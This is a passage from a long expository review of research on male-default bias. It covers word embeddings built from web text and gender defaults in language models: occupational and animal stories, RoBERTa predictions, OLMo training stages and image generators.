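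This check also provides the best evidence that frequency is not the whole explanation. The imbalance is greatest among pronouns. In the Wikipedia counts, "he", "his" and "him" make up 94 percent of occurrences of the eight male words. Among the remaining words, "female" is more common than "male" and "girl" is more common than "boy". Some other pairs, such as "guys" and "gals", probably still favour men. But if the frequency of the pronouns had produced the male lean, removing them should have shrunk it considerably.

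However, removing masculine generics from the word lists does not remove them from the text. In "A person should keep his word", for example, "person" appears near "his", just as "gentleman" does in sentences about a particular gentleman. This shared neighbour makes the two words' embeddings more similar. Masculine generics can therefore bring "person" closer to "gentleman", "lad" and other words for men, even when "his" is not on the list. To rule this out, researchers would have to replace the generic pronouns in the text with "their" and train new embeddings.

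Bailey and colleagues accept that generics may strengthen the bias, since hearing "he" used for anybody could teach speakers that men can stand for people in general. If so, generics are one cause of the male default and should not be removed. That is reasonable when testing whether written English ties people to men, but a grammatical habit learned at school is weak evidence that writers think of people as men. The check on the word lists does not separate the two.

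### The choice of words for women

"Femme", "girly" and "missus" are on the women's list without close male equivalents. "Femme" is a French word with specialised uses in English, "girly" usually describes clothes or tastes, and "the missus" means somebody's wife. None is a likely neighbour of words like "humanity", so they may lower the women's average for reasons unrelated to androcentrism.

Three words out of 38 can matter when the gap is so small. If all three had a similarity of 0 to the words for people, removing them would raise the women's average from 0.14 to about 0.152, closing more than two thirds of the gap. If they were half as similar as the average word, removing them would close about a third. The real effect is probably smaller, because the men's list also contains marginal words such as "fella" and "gent". The leave-one-out analysis would not have revealed the combined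 effect of these three.

Pornography could affect more of the list. When Caliskan and colleagues grouped the 1,000 most frequent words with a clear female lean in GloVe, two of the eleven groups consisted of sexual and obscene terms. "Girl", "girls" and "teen" fell into these groups, although their main meanings are not sexual. Pornographic contexts would make "girls" less similar to "citizenry" or "individuals" than "boys" is, because they would move words for women away from words for people and leave words for men where they were. This would still be a bias in how the web portrays women, but a different one from treating men as the standard human being.

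*Intersectional Male-Centric and White-Centric Biases in Collective Concepts* also found a male lean, using about 4,000 first names. Names have no equivalent of "girly" or "missus", so odd word choices in the original lists are unlikely to fully explain the lean. Using names does not solve the frequency problem, because men's names may also occur more often than women's.

### Who wrote the text

Men may write more of the web than women do, and in experiments they favour their own gender more than women do when picturing a typical person. The male bias in web text might therefore reflect how men write rather than how the whole community does. Bailey and colleagues tested this by repeating their analysis with embeddings from biomedical research papers and clinical notes. They reasoned that if men were responsible for the bias, it should be larger in these texts, because men are even more over-represented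 among biomedical authors than among web authors. The bias was virtually the same as in the web text.

Bailey and colleagues say only that this makes the explanation "somewhat unlikely", which may still be too strong. They did not know the gender of the authors in either collection. Their evidence that men dominate biomedical authorship comes from a study of one British research centre, and nurses, most of whom are women, may have written many of the clinical notes.

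Even if the assumption about authors is correct, the expected change is small. Suppose that a share m of the text comes from men, and that men's writing has a bias of a and women's writing has none:

bias in the whole text = m × a

Suppose, for illustration, that men wrote 60 percent of the web text and 75 percent of the biomedical text. To produce the observed bias of 0.017 in the web text, a would have to be 0.028. The bias in the biomedical text would then be 0.75 × 0.028 = 0.021. The difference of 0.004 is no larger than the standard error of the original estimate, so the biases could look "virtually the same" even if all of the bias came from men.

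The two collections also differ in much more than who wrote them. Medical texts have their own conventions for describing patients, which could raise or lower the similarity between "person" and "male" and so hide an effect of authorship. A direct test would compare embeddings from text by women with embeddings from text by men, as Bailey and colleagues recommend. For now, the better evidence comes from the psychological experiments in which women, like men, were quicker to link men with words for people.

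The biomedical result is more useful against some of the other objections. Medical journals contain little pornography, celebrity gossip or sports news, so the male lean does not depend on those parts of the web.

### Other languages and the human species

In the abstract of their 2022 article, Bailey and colleagues call the finding "a fundamental bias in our species' collective view of itself". But the embeddings come from English pages in a single crawl, and they note that most pages in Common Crawl date from within a year or two of being collected. Most human beings do not speak English, and many who do had written nothing on the web by 2017.

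Later in the article, Bailey and colleagues leave open whether the bias comes from features of English. They place English between Spanish, which marks gender on nouns, adjectives and pronouns, and Turkish, which marks it on none of these. They suggest that a language with more gender marking has fewer neutral words and more masculine generics, so it might have a stronger male default.

Testing this in another language takes more than translating the word lists. In Spanish, the word *persona* is grammatically feminine even when it refers to a man, so it takes feminine articles and adjectives, as words for women do. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) found that the grammatical gender of nouns for objects, such as "moon" and "sun", had a stronger effect on embeddings than stereotypes linking men with careers and women with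 family. A Spanish test with *persona* might therefore find a female lean that comes from grammar rather than from how Spanish speakers think of people.

A generic "he" cannot explain a male lean in Turkish pronouns, because they do not mark gender. For *Gender Bias in Turkish Word Embeddings* (2024), Altinok trained embeddings on 20 billion words of Turkish web text with a program based on fastText. Of the 250,000 words in the vocabulary, 87 percent were closer to *erkek* ("man") than to *kadın* ("woman"), as were 962 of 973 pronoun forms. The eleven exceptions include *seninle* ("with you") and *kime* ("to whom").

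But if 87 percent of all words lean male, including words for clothes and electronic devices, the method itself may favour *erkek*. Altinok used a single pair of words, so any peculiarity of *erkek* or *kadın* affects every score. The scores are also dot products rather than cosines, so they depend on vector length. If the vector for *erkek* is longer, most words will lean male for that reason alone. Pronoun forms lean male more often than the vocabulary as a whole (99 percent against 87 percent), but many are variants of the same few pronouns, and some, such as *neresi* ("which part"), do not refer to people. The Turkish results are compatible with a male default but are not a replication of the 2022 study.

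In Scientific American's *How Dozens of Languages Help Build Gender Stereotypes*, a researcher describes her team's study of 25 languages, in which speakers of languages with more pairs like "waiter" and "waitress" had stronger gender stereotypes on the implicit association test. Grammatical gender, as in French and Spanish, made no difference. This counts somewhat against the idea that more gender marking means more bias. But the study concerned stereotypes, and a language could have strong stereotypes about careers without a strong male default, or the reverse.

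Psychological research offers better support for a male default outside English. For example, *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns* reports that neutral pronouns in Finnish and Turkish have a male bias.

The 2022 finding applies to English web pages from around 2017. Supporting a claim about "our species' collective view of itself" would require similar results from text in many unrelated languages, with separate checks for the grammar of each.

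## What passes from training text into a language model

Language models learn largely from web text, so they could pick up the male bias that Bailey and colleagues found in words like "person". However, "male bias" can mean several different things in a model, and a study of one may reveal little about the others.

| What can lean male | Example | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| An association in the text | Writers use "person" more like "he" than like "she" | Word embeddings, or counts of words that occur together |
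| An association inside the model | The model's vector for "person" is closer to its vector for "he" | Comparing vectors, or tracing a prediction to its sources |
| The default gender | "He" is the likeliest next word after "The person said that" | Comparing the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" |
| The share of the output | Most characters in the model's stories are men | Counting men and women in many responses |

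How often a model with a male default writes "he" depends on how the program running it picks words. Suppose that after "The person at the desk said that", a base model gives "he" a probability of 0.45, "she" 0.30 and "they" 0.25, so its default gender is male. If the program always picks the most likely word, it will write "he" every time. If it picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, it will write "he" 45 percent of the time.

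If post-training teaches the model to write "they" for anyone whose gender is unstated, the male default disappears, although the vector for "person" may still be closer to "he" than to "she". The output could still be mostly about men, because it also depends on what users ask for, and some topics, such as the history of the papacy, are mostly about men.

### Do association scores predict behaviour?

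*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compares scores on the word-embedding association test (WEAT) with the behaviour of programs that use the same embeddings, across several tasks and languages. A program counts as biased if it finds more of the correct answers for one group than for another, or if its answers for one group are more reliable. Higher WEAT scores corresponded to more biased programs only in very restricted settings. In many cases there was no relationship, or the opposite one. The paper advises against using the WEAT to measure bias in models but recommends it for describing bias in human texts, which is closer to how Bailey and colleagues used embeddings. Their finding about web text could therefore be correct but predict a program's behaviour poorly.

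Part of the mismatch arose because the two kinds of measure captured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the comparison with the WEAT's words taken from the tests of the programs' behaviour. The correlations were moderate to high for coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, but remained close to zero for detecting hate speech. Even embeddings with a neutral WEAT score of 0 produced a gap of about 0.1 in coreference accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

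*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) shows that such correlations can depend on which sentences are used to measure them. Earlier researchers had found a strong relationship between a measure of bias inside a language model and the model's behaviour, using the same set of sentences to measure both. When the internal measure was taken with a different set of sentences, it accounted for only 2.5 percent of the variation in behaviour (r² = 0.025).

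More recent models show a similar gap between association and behaviour, although the evidence concerns social class. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight models on Chilean surnames, some typical of the elite. Each model first divided 100 points among levels of social status for each surname. Seven of the eight gave reliably more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones, with a difference of 62 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models then scored applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, and the applicants' records were identical except for the name. In five models the effect of an elite surname was at most a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction, and the other three showed no consistent advantage for the elite.

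Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.633), but with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The applicants' records also gave the models better evidence than a surname. A model that has to choose a pronoun for "the person at the desk" has no such evidence, so an association could matter more.

Abdullah X also gave the models the option to answer that a surname was not enough to judge someone's status. Four of them chose it every time, although all four had given elite surnames more high-status points when they had to judge. Writing "they" similarly avoids choosing a gender. A test that allows only "he" or "she" can therefore reveal an association that the model would not otherwise express.

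### Pronoun counts and a network's default

Masculine pronouns are far more common than feminine ones in the training text that researchers have counted. In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) examined a network trained on Wikipedia text in which "he" was nearly four times as frequent as "she". The 2021 Wikipedia counts show a similar imbalance. In *Transcending the "Male Code"*, Seaborn, Chandra and Fabre (2023) searched two collections of text made for voice assistants, including one for assistants like Amazon's Alexa, for gendered names, pronouns and words like "businessman". The gendered language they found mostly showed a masculine bias.

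A model that predicts such text accurately has to expect "he" more often than "she". Jumelet and colleagues looked for this expectation inside a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a design that developers used widely before today's models. For every word it might write next, such a network calculates a score from the context and adds a constant:

score(word) = contribution of the context + constant of the word

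The constant was 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". The ratio between two words' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their scores, so the constants alone make "he" e^1.66, or about 5.3, times as probable as "she". This is not far from the training text, where "he" is nearly four times as common. The constants may therefore mostly reflect how common each pronoun is.

The constants in the network's gates, which control what information it keeps from one word to the next, also contributed to the male default. When Jumelet and colleagues looked at the effect of the gate constants without the final constants, "he" still scored higher in at least 92 percent of sentences about people of stated gender.

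They then tested how much information it took to overcome the default. Some sentences stated people's gender explicitly, as in "The father likes the woman, because". Others used jobs with a gender stereotype, such as doctor and nurse. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the network gave "he" a higher probability than "she" as the next word.

| People in the sentence | Explicit gender | Stereotyped jobs |
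|---|---|---|
| Two male | 100 | 100 |
| Male subject, female object | 58.6 | 94.6 |
| Female subject, male object | 37.0 | 88.8 |
| Two female | 1.2 | 84.6 |

Two explicitly female people were enough to make the network prefer "she" almost every time. Two people in stereotypically female jobs were not, and it still preferred "he" in 85 percent of those sentences. In this network, the male default was stronger than the stereotype. (The percentages show how often "he" scored higher, not by how much.)

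The greater frequency of "he" may not fully explain the default, because a network's default is not always the more common option. Jumelet and colleagues found that the same network treated singular verbs as the default and needed evidence to predict a plural one, even though the plural forms in the test were over five times as frequent in its training text. It is unclear why the two cases differ.

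### Gender inside more recent models

In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan (2026) measured gender associations in 12 language models, from word embeddings to recent generative models. They placed about 100,000 English words and phrases on a scale from female to male in each model. They then compared these positions with people's ratings of how concrete each term was, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete).

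In all 12 models, more abstract terms were more closely associated with men. The 10 percent of terms most associated with women had an average concreteness of 3.42, compared with 2.83 for the 10 percent most associated with men. Among words for communication, for example, "crying" and "whisper" were more concrete and more associated with women, while "justify" and "vindicate" were more abstract and more associated with men. The average correlation between concreteness and male association was −0.174, so concreteness accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in gender association. For single words, the correlation was weaker, at −0.085, and slightly positive in one model. Controlling for word frequency hardly changed the single-word correlation, so the pattern is less likely to be another by-product of frequency.

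This is evidence that recent models still have a general male lean in part of their vocabulary, but it is not a test of "person". The pattern remained when Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan removed nouns for people, so it does not depend on those nouns. It also does not predict that all of them lean male. An abstract word such as "humanity" should, but "person" is fairly concrete because a person can be seen and touched. Abstractness could also explain part of the 2022 finding, since some words on its list, such as "humanity" and "citizenry", may lean male because they are abstract and not because they refer to people.

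A direct test would put the 2022 word lists through a current open model and compare words for people with other words of the same frequency and concreteness. The words would also need to appear in whole sentences, since a modern model gives "person" a different vector in each one.

### What RoBERTa puts in place of "person"

In *Crossing the Gender Binary*, Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert (2026) tested "person" more directly, though they used a model's predictions rather than its vectors. They hid the words "man", "woman" and "person", or their plurals, in sentences from novels and had RoBERTa, a 2019 model that predicts hidden words as BERT does, guess what was missing.

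The sentences came from 700 randomly chosen English-language novels and 336 works of science fiction, mostly from the twentieth century. For each hidden word and each collection, Liu and colleagues drew 500 sentences at random and repeated this five times. Another language model, Gemini, sorted the guesses by gender. The table gives the percentage of guesses in each category.

| Hidden word | Collection | Male guess | Female guess | Neutral guess |
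|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Man" or "men" | General fiction | 41.7 | 8.2 | 27.7 |
| | Science fiction | 39.8 | 9.5 | 30.1 |
| "Woman" or "women" | General fiction | 16.8 | 34.3 | 24.2 |
| | Science fiction | 17.2 | 34.4 | 26.9 |
| "Person" or "people" | General fiction | 14.9 | 7.5 | 52.4 |
| | Science fiction | 11.4 | 5.1 | 57.4 |

The remaining guesses fell into other categories, such as gender-neutral words. In both collections, guesses for "person" were male about twice as often as female, and guesses for "woman" were male about twice as often as guesses for "man" were female. Neutral guesses were more likely in science fiction, but male words still made up 69 percent of the gendered guesses for "person", compared with 67 percent in general fiction.

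These figures combine two things that Bailey and colleagues tried to keep apart, how well a sentence suits each word and how common each word is. By the rules of probability,

P(man | sentence) / P(woman | sentence) = [P(sentence | man) / P(sentence | woman)] × [P(man) / P(woman)]

The first fraction on the right compares how often the sentence would occur around each word, and the second compares how common the two words are. Only the first bears on whether writers use "person" more like "man". Suppose a sentence suits a man and a woman equally well, so the first fraction is 1, but "man" is twice as common in the training text. An accurate model would then give "man" twice the probability of "woman". The ratio of 14.9 to 7.5 for "person" could therefore come entirely from word frequency. It would still be a male default in the model's predictions, but it would not show that the model's concept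 of a person is closer to its concept of a man.

Frequency could also explain the difference between "man" and "woman". Liu and colleagues drew equal numbers of sentences for each word, but a model that assigns a higher probability to men will make more mistakes about women.

The neutral guesses are harder to reconcile with a strong male default. If a man is the default person and a woman is a special case, RoBERTa should replace "man" with a neutral word much more often than "woman". In general fiction, the difference was only 3.5 percentage points. However, Liu and colleagues had first removed sentences in which "man" meant humankind, where "person" or "people" would fit best.

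Liu and colleagues argue that "man" and "woman" become neutral in different ways. "Man" became "person" in phrases that count or rank, such as "the last man in the world", while "woman" did so in phrases that describe a type, such as "the sort of woman who has active imagination". This difference would fit the idea of women as a special case, but the argument rests on twelve examples that they selected, and they do not report how common each pattern was.

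The novels also affect the result. In Harold Bindloss's *His Lady's Pleasure* (1913), a character calls themselves "an essentially practical person", and RoBERTa gave "man" a probability of 0.82. That may be a sensible prediction for fiction of that period, but it is less sensible for "the person who had invented brain sockets" in Pat Cadigan's *Synners* (1991). That person is a woman, but RoBERTa's top prediction was "man", and none of its top five was female. Other words in a sentence, such as "his", can also reveal that a character is male, and then a male prediction is correct rather than a default. RoBERTa might predict differently on news reports or emails, and a newer model might predict differently on the same novels.

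### From Dolma to OLMo 7B

To find out how much a model takes from its training text, researchers need access to both. Both are public for OLMo 7B, whose training text, Dolma, contains about three trillion tokens. *How far can bias go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compares the model with its training text for 220 occupations.

One study sampled 100,000 documents from Dolma for each of 220 occupations and counted the gendered words that appeared in the same sentence as the job. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 85 percent. For most occupations, women's share was also lower than in United States labour statistics, so the real imbalance does not fully explain the one in the text. However, the counts do not show who held the job, because a sentence such as "He thanked the nurse" counts as a male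 mention of a nurse.

Thaler and colleagues then gave the base model sentence openings, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", and generated 50 continuations for each combination of prompt, occupation and settings. They did the same with two later versions of the model: OLMo 7B SFT, whose training added instructions and responses, and OLMo 7B Instruct, whose training also added preferences.

The table shows how women's share of the gendered texts changed from Dolma to each model, and how far the average occupation was from an even split of men and women.

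| | Change in women's share (percentage points) | Average distance from an even split (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | | 25 |
| OLMo 7B (base) | −8.5 | 35 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | +10.5 | 21 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | +27.1 | 25 |

Women's share was low in the training text and even lower in the base model's output. Thaler and colleagues call this amplification "slight" in one place and "significant" in another. They also describe a strong correlation in which occupations with more female words in Dolma tended to have more women in the base model's output. This is good evidence that a base model learns the gender associations of occupations from its training text, since this one had no other training.

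Post-training reversed the overall imbalance. In the Instruct model's output, women were the majority in most occupations, but the average occupation was still as far from an even gender split as in Dolma.

The correlation with the training text also fell, to "moderate to low". It would have stayed the same if post-training had added 27 points to women's share in every occupation, but the changes were very uneven. In the Instruct model, women's share rose by 52 points in the life and social sciences, from roughly a quarter to more than three quarters, but by only 10 points in construction and 7 in installation and repair. The manual jobs that people associate with men therefore remained among the least female.

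Thaler and colleagues think that the text used in post-training probably caused this shift towards women, but they did not analyse that text in depth. Part of the shift may instead have come from the prompts, because they gave the base model unfinished sentences but asked the later versions to describe a person, often "a specific person". They did not test how much this difference contributed.

Within each model, the type of prompt and the method of picking words together explained less than 3 percent of the variation in women's share. But all the methods involved some chance. Always picking the most likely word could have produced a much larger imbalance, as in the example of the person at the desk.

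Another limitation, which affects the later versions in particular, is that Thaler and colleagues discarded every text that contained no gendered words or a mixture of male and female ones. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 descriptions, of which 900 use only "they", 70 only "she" and 30 only "he". The researchers would count its output as 70 percent female, although only 7 percent of the descriptions are about women. The results therefore show how the single-gender texts divided between male and female, but not how many texts were neutral or mixed.

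## Which gender current models choose when none is stated

Post-training changed the workers OLMo 7B described from mostly men to mostly women. Newer models also tend to make workers women, but when they give a talking animal a gender, it is nearly always male. GPT-4o, which appears in studies of both workers and animals, made most of its workers women but produced roughly 14 masculine animals for every feminine one.

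### Talking animals

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to finish a line in which an animal says, for example, "I must go to the river" and then arrives there. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and it went to a farm, kitchen, river or store. Each model completed every combination 50 times at each of two or three temperatures, a setting that controls how random the word choice is. A program then picked out the pronouns that referred to the animal in the resulting 23,800 stories, which were up to three sentences long.

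The table gives the percentage of stories in each category. The last column leaves out the stories without a gender.

| | Masculine | Feminine | No gender | Masculine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 33.0 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7 | 1.7 | 35.6 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 40.2 | 2.8 | 57.0 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 62.0 | 90 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 71.9 | 99 |
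| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 11.5 | 3.2 | 85.3 | 78 |
| All 23,800 stories | 40.6 | 2.2 | 57.2 | 95 |
| Human survey | 39.8 | 13.4 | 46.7 | 75 |

Stories without a gender either called the animal "it" or repeated a name such as "the pig". More than half of the feminine animals were cats. Bears were feminine in only 8 of 3,400 stories. The true number of feminine animals may be lower, because the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that a fifth of the stories the program had labelled feminine belonged in another category.

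The human figures come from 1,327 readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine of data journalism, who completed almost the same line. To keep them from thinking about gender, the instructions presented the task as a repeat of a 1980s study of prediction. These readers are not a representative sample of English speakers, and among those who stated their gender, women outnumbered men 578 to 413.

The readers' animals all went to the river, so it is fairer to compare them with only the models' river animals. Of these, 31.6 percent were masculine, a lower share than in the models' other settings, and 2.8 percent were feminine. The models wrote somewhat fewer masculine animals than the readers did, and about a fifth as many feminine ones. On average, then, the models differ from people mainly in how rarely they write about females.

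The models also left out gender more often than people did, but not for every animal. In the river stories, 89 percent of the models' cats had no gender, compared with 53 percent of the readers' cats. For birds, the figures were 99 and 64 percent. Dogs, which the models usually made male, had no gender in 36 percent of the models' stories and 43 percent of the readers'. According to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), an earlier survey of 300 popular children's books found that cats and birds were among the few animals slightly more often female than male. The models therefore left out gender most often for the animals most likely to be female.

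The 23,800 stories came from only 28 different lines and six models, and a model that completes the same line 50 times often repeats itself, so they are weaker evidence than 23,800 independent stories would be. The models also differed widely, with GPT-5.1 making its animals masculine almost six times as often as OLMo 3 did.

### Workers

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to write the opening of a story and include the full name of a main character with a given occupation. They did this 75 times for each of 106 occupations, each time in a new conversation, and inferred the character's gender from the name.

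Across the ten models, women made up at least 80 percent of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did so in only five. In every model, the median share of men across occupations was below 20 percent, compared with 47 percent in United States labour statistics.

The order of the occupations, from most female to most male, remained conventional. Chen and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares the occupations two at a time:

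τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4o's order of occupations with people's ratings of how masculine each occupation seems, and found a τ of 0.57. Ignoring ties, about 78 percent of the 5,565 pairs of occupations were in the same order. Agreement with labour statistics was slightly lower, at 0.54. All ten models agreed more with the ratings than with the statistics, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the models follow stereotypes more closely than reality. Part of the difference may come from the statistics, which combine some occupations that the ratings keep separate, such as "writer" and "author".

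van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium write more than a million short profiles of workers in 41 occupations. The models usually gave everyone in an occupation the same gender. In the median occupation, the more common gender accounted for every profile from DeepSeek and Mistral, 99 percent of those from GPT-4 and 89 percent of those from Gemini.

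In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender in the profiles was the opposite of the real one. In 20 of these, most of the profiles were of women although most real workers are men, and in the other seven it was the reverse. Women are 23 percent of chefs in the United States but made up 59 to 100 percent of chefs in each of the four models' profiles.

When a model nearly always picks the likelier gender, a small shift in its probabilities can greatly change the output. Suppose a model gives women a probability of 30, 40, 45, 48 and 60 percent in five occupations, and always writes the likelier gender. Women then appear in only one of the five. If post-training adds six percentage points to each probability, the third and fourth occupations rise to 51 and 54 percent, and women's share of the characters triples from 20 to 60 percent. The large surplus of women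 in some studies could therefore come from a modest change inside the models, although van der Linden and colleagues did not measure the underlying probabilities.

Their estimates of the overall lean are less consistent than these reversals. At the median occupation, women's share was 7 to 11 points higher than in the labour statistics for three models, and about 8 points lower for Gemini. Yet the estimate for all four models together is 6 points below the statistics.

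Other studies found little or no surplus of women. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) reports that open-ended prompts produced feminine characters only slightly more often than census figures would predict (a ratio of 1.07), and that ChatGPT 4's student characters skewed masculine. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports a gap of only about 2 percent between women and men in stories about workers.

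The second of these results may reflect models balancing their stories against one another. With a method designed to reduce bias, Claude wrote exactly 12 stories about women and 12 about men for 21 of 25 occupations. If an independent coin toss decided the gender in each story, an exact split would be expected for about four of the 25. Van der Linden and colleagues sent each request separately to prevent this kind of balancing.

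### Where the female lean enters OLMo 3

Most developers release only the finished model, so outsiders cannot see when in training it starts to lean towards women. For OLMo 3, the Allen Institute for AI also released the training data and the model's earlier stages. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) uses these releases to compare the base model with the model after each of the three stages of post-training, which train it on example responses, then preferences, then rewards.

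Each version included the person's occupation and whether they had attended university. The model then wrote a narrative of up to 300 words, and another model classified the person as male, female or neither. The study used 15 occupations and produced 9,600 narratives from prompts that did not state a gender.

The table compares the odds of a female character after each stage with the odds in the base model. Odds are the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man, leaving out narratives where the character's gender is unclear. The last column shows what each ratio would mean for an occupation in which the base model wrote equal numbers of women and men.

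| Version of OLMo 3 | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Women, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After example responses | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
| After preferences | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| After rewards | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

Most of the increase came with the first stage, but this comparison is also the least certain because the prompts changed at the same point. The base model continued a text that ended with words such as "The carpenter is", while the later versions were instructed to write a narrative. The three later versions had identical prompts, so they can be compared more directly, but the increase from 2.31 to 3.14 is small relative to the uncertainty.

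Occupation mattered far more than training stage. The odds that a model chose a woman were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist. University education doubled the odds of a woman.

Gadhia and colleagues then looked for a cause in the roughly 2.1 million examples used in the first stage. Words for women, such as "she" and "mother", occurred 7.7 percent more often than words for men (2,412,130 times versus 2,239,724). If the model had matched this ratio, the odds of it choosing a woman would be about 1.08, far too low to explain the increase. Mentions of occupations in the examples were mostly male.

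Neither count rules out the training examples as the cause. Gadhia and colleagues classified the users' requests to find the gender of workers, but this kind of training mainly teaches a model to imitate the responses. A few thousand sample stories with female heroes could teach the model to write about women without greatly changing the total number of words like "she". Counting the main characters in the sample stories would be a better test.

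More surprisingly, the base model already gave women a larger share than labour statistics do in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered. The older OLMo 7B base model had leaned strongly towards men. There are several possible reasons for the difference, and no experiment has separated them:

- **The prompts.** OLMo 7B continued the openings of sentences, while the prompt for OLMo 3 describes a writing task and asks for missing details, with name, gender and ethnicity as examples. Mentioning gender and ethnicity may itself suggest a less conventional character.
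- **The training text.** Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *Man Made Language Models?*, note that language models write a growing share of the web. A newer base model may have learned from stories by chatbots that already favoured women.
- **The measurement.** The classifier for OLMo 3 could use names, so it could assign a gender to texts that Thaler and colleagues' count of gendered words would have left out.

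Running both sets of prompts on both base models would show how much of the difference comes from the prompts.

### The same model with a different question

Experiments with older models show how much the form of a question can matter. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Döll, Döhring and Müller, 2024) tested four models on 45 occupations in four ways. The models filled in a missing pronoun, chose the likelier of two sentences that differed only in the pronoun, continued an unfinished sentence, or listed ten first names for people in the job. In the three pronoun tasks, they could use only male or female pronouns, not "they".

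For each task, Döll and colleagues fitted a straight line relating women's share of the model's answers to their share of each occupation's workforce. GPT-4o's line for complete sentences is 0.686 + 0.329 × the share of women in the job, so an occupation with equal numbers of women and men gives 0.686 + 0.329 × 0.5 = 0.85, or 85 percent women. The table shows the same calculation for every model and task.

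| Model | Missing pronoun | Complete sentences | Unfinished sentence | Ten first names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20% | 77% | 25% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 85% | 40% | 37% |
| PaLM 2 | 40% | 76% | 43% | 43% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 29% | 70% | 35% | 46% |

All four models leaned female when they compared complete sentences and male in the other tasks. The task affected the result more than the model did. GPT-4o therefore has no single default gender for workers.

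The results for names may also help explain why GPT-4o leaned slightly male here but strongly female in the stories that Chen and colleagues collected. A model that lists ten names can balance them. In one example list for cashiers, women's and men's names alternate, starting with Emily. A story needs only one main character, so if a model tends to name a woman first, most of its stories will be about women. This is a guess, because Döll and colleagues do not report which names came first.

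Models can also default to male when shown pictures of workers. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four models on pictures of faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupations. When asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned a gender. When they had to guess the gender, all four usually answered "male", even for most jobs that women dominate. They answered "male" for 88 to 97 percent of the hairdressers, although 92 percent of hairdressers in the United States are women. They also answered "male" for every chef, whereas the four text models tested by van der Linden and colleagues made most chefs women.

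The faceless figures may have looked male. A person checked the pictures and removed any with visible signs of gender, but body shape and clothing can still suggest a gender. Changing the clothes from blue to pink considerably weakened the models' internal association between the figures and men.

### Prompts about "a person"

A prompt that mentions only "a person" avoids the stereotypes attached to jobs and animals, and is the closest match to the finding about web text. The largest such test, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026), used two image generators in late January 2026 to produce 400 photorealistic images from each of four neutral phrases. A face-analysis program classified each image as showing a man or a woman. The table gives the percentage classified as men.

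| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "A human being" | 99.2 | 13.5 |
| "An individual" | 92.0 | 10.2 |
| "A person" | 63.7 | 1.0 |
| "Someone" | 27.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 70.6 | 6.3 |

The two generators have opposite defaults, and GPT Image changes from almost all men to mostly women depending on the phrase. The 2022 study's list of words for people included both "person" and "someone", so a general male lean in web text does not predict these results. Image generators also learn from pictures, which may show women more often or in different ways. The faces people pictured in the experiments by Kunst and colleagues also looked female.

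The evidence from text is much more limited. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) describes 40 ChatGPT stories about "a person", in which some characters had names such as Mark or Sarah and others had neutral names such as Alex. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of German, some descriptions of "a fictional person" gave no gender. *ProText* (2026) gives examples of GPT and Gemini rewriting messages from people of unstated gender using words such as "individual" and "customer". These examples show that models can avoid choosing a gender, but not how often they avoid it or which gender they choose when they don't.

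The newest text models in these tests of default gender, such as GPT-5.1 and OLMo 3, date from 2025. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues), a large study from November 2026, does not show which gender newer models assume, because its prompts state one. It asked 16 models for bedtime stories for a son or a daughter. Stories for sons contained 8.5 percent more words about agency, such as ability and assertiveness, and 6.7 percent fewer about warmth and relationships.

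### Masculine generics in French

Most requests to a chatbot are not for stories. An answer about how to prepare for an exam, for example, might mention students in general. The English word "students" has no gender, but a French writer normally has to choose between the masculine *étudiants* and the feminine *étudiantes*, and by convention the masculine also covers mixed groups.

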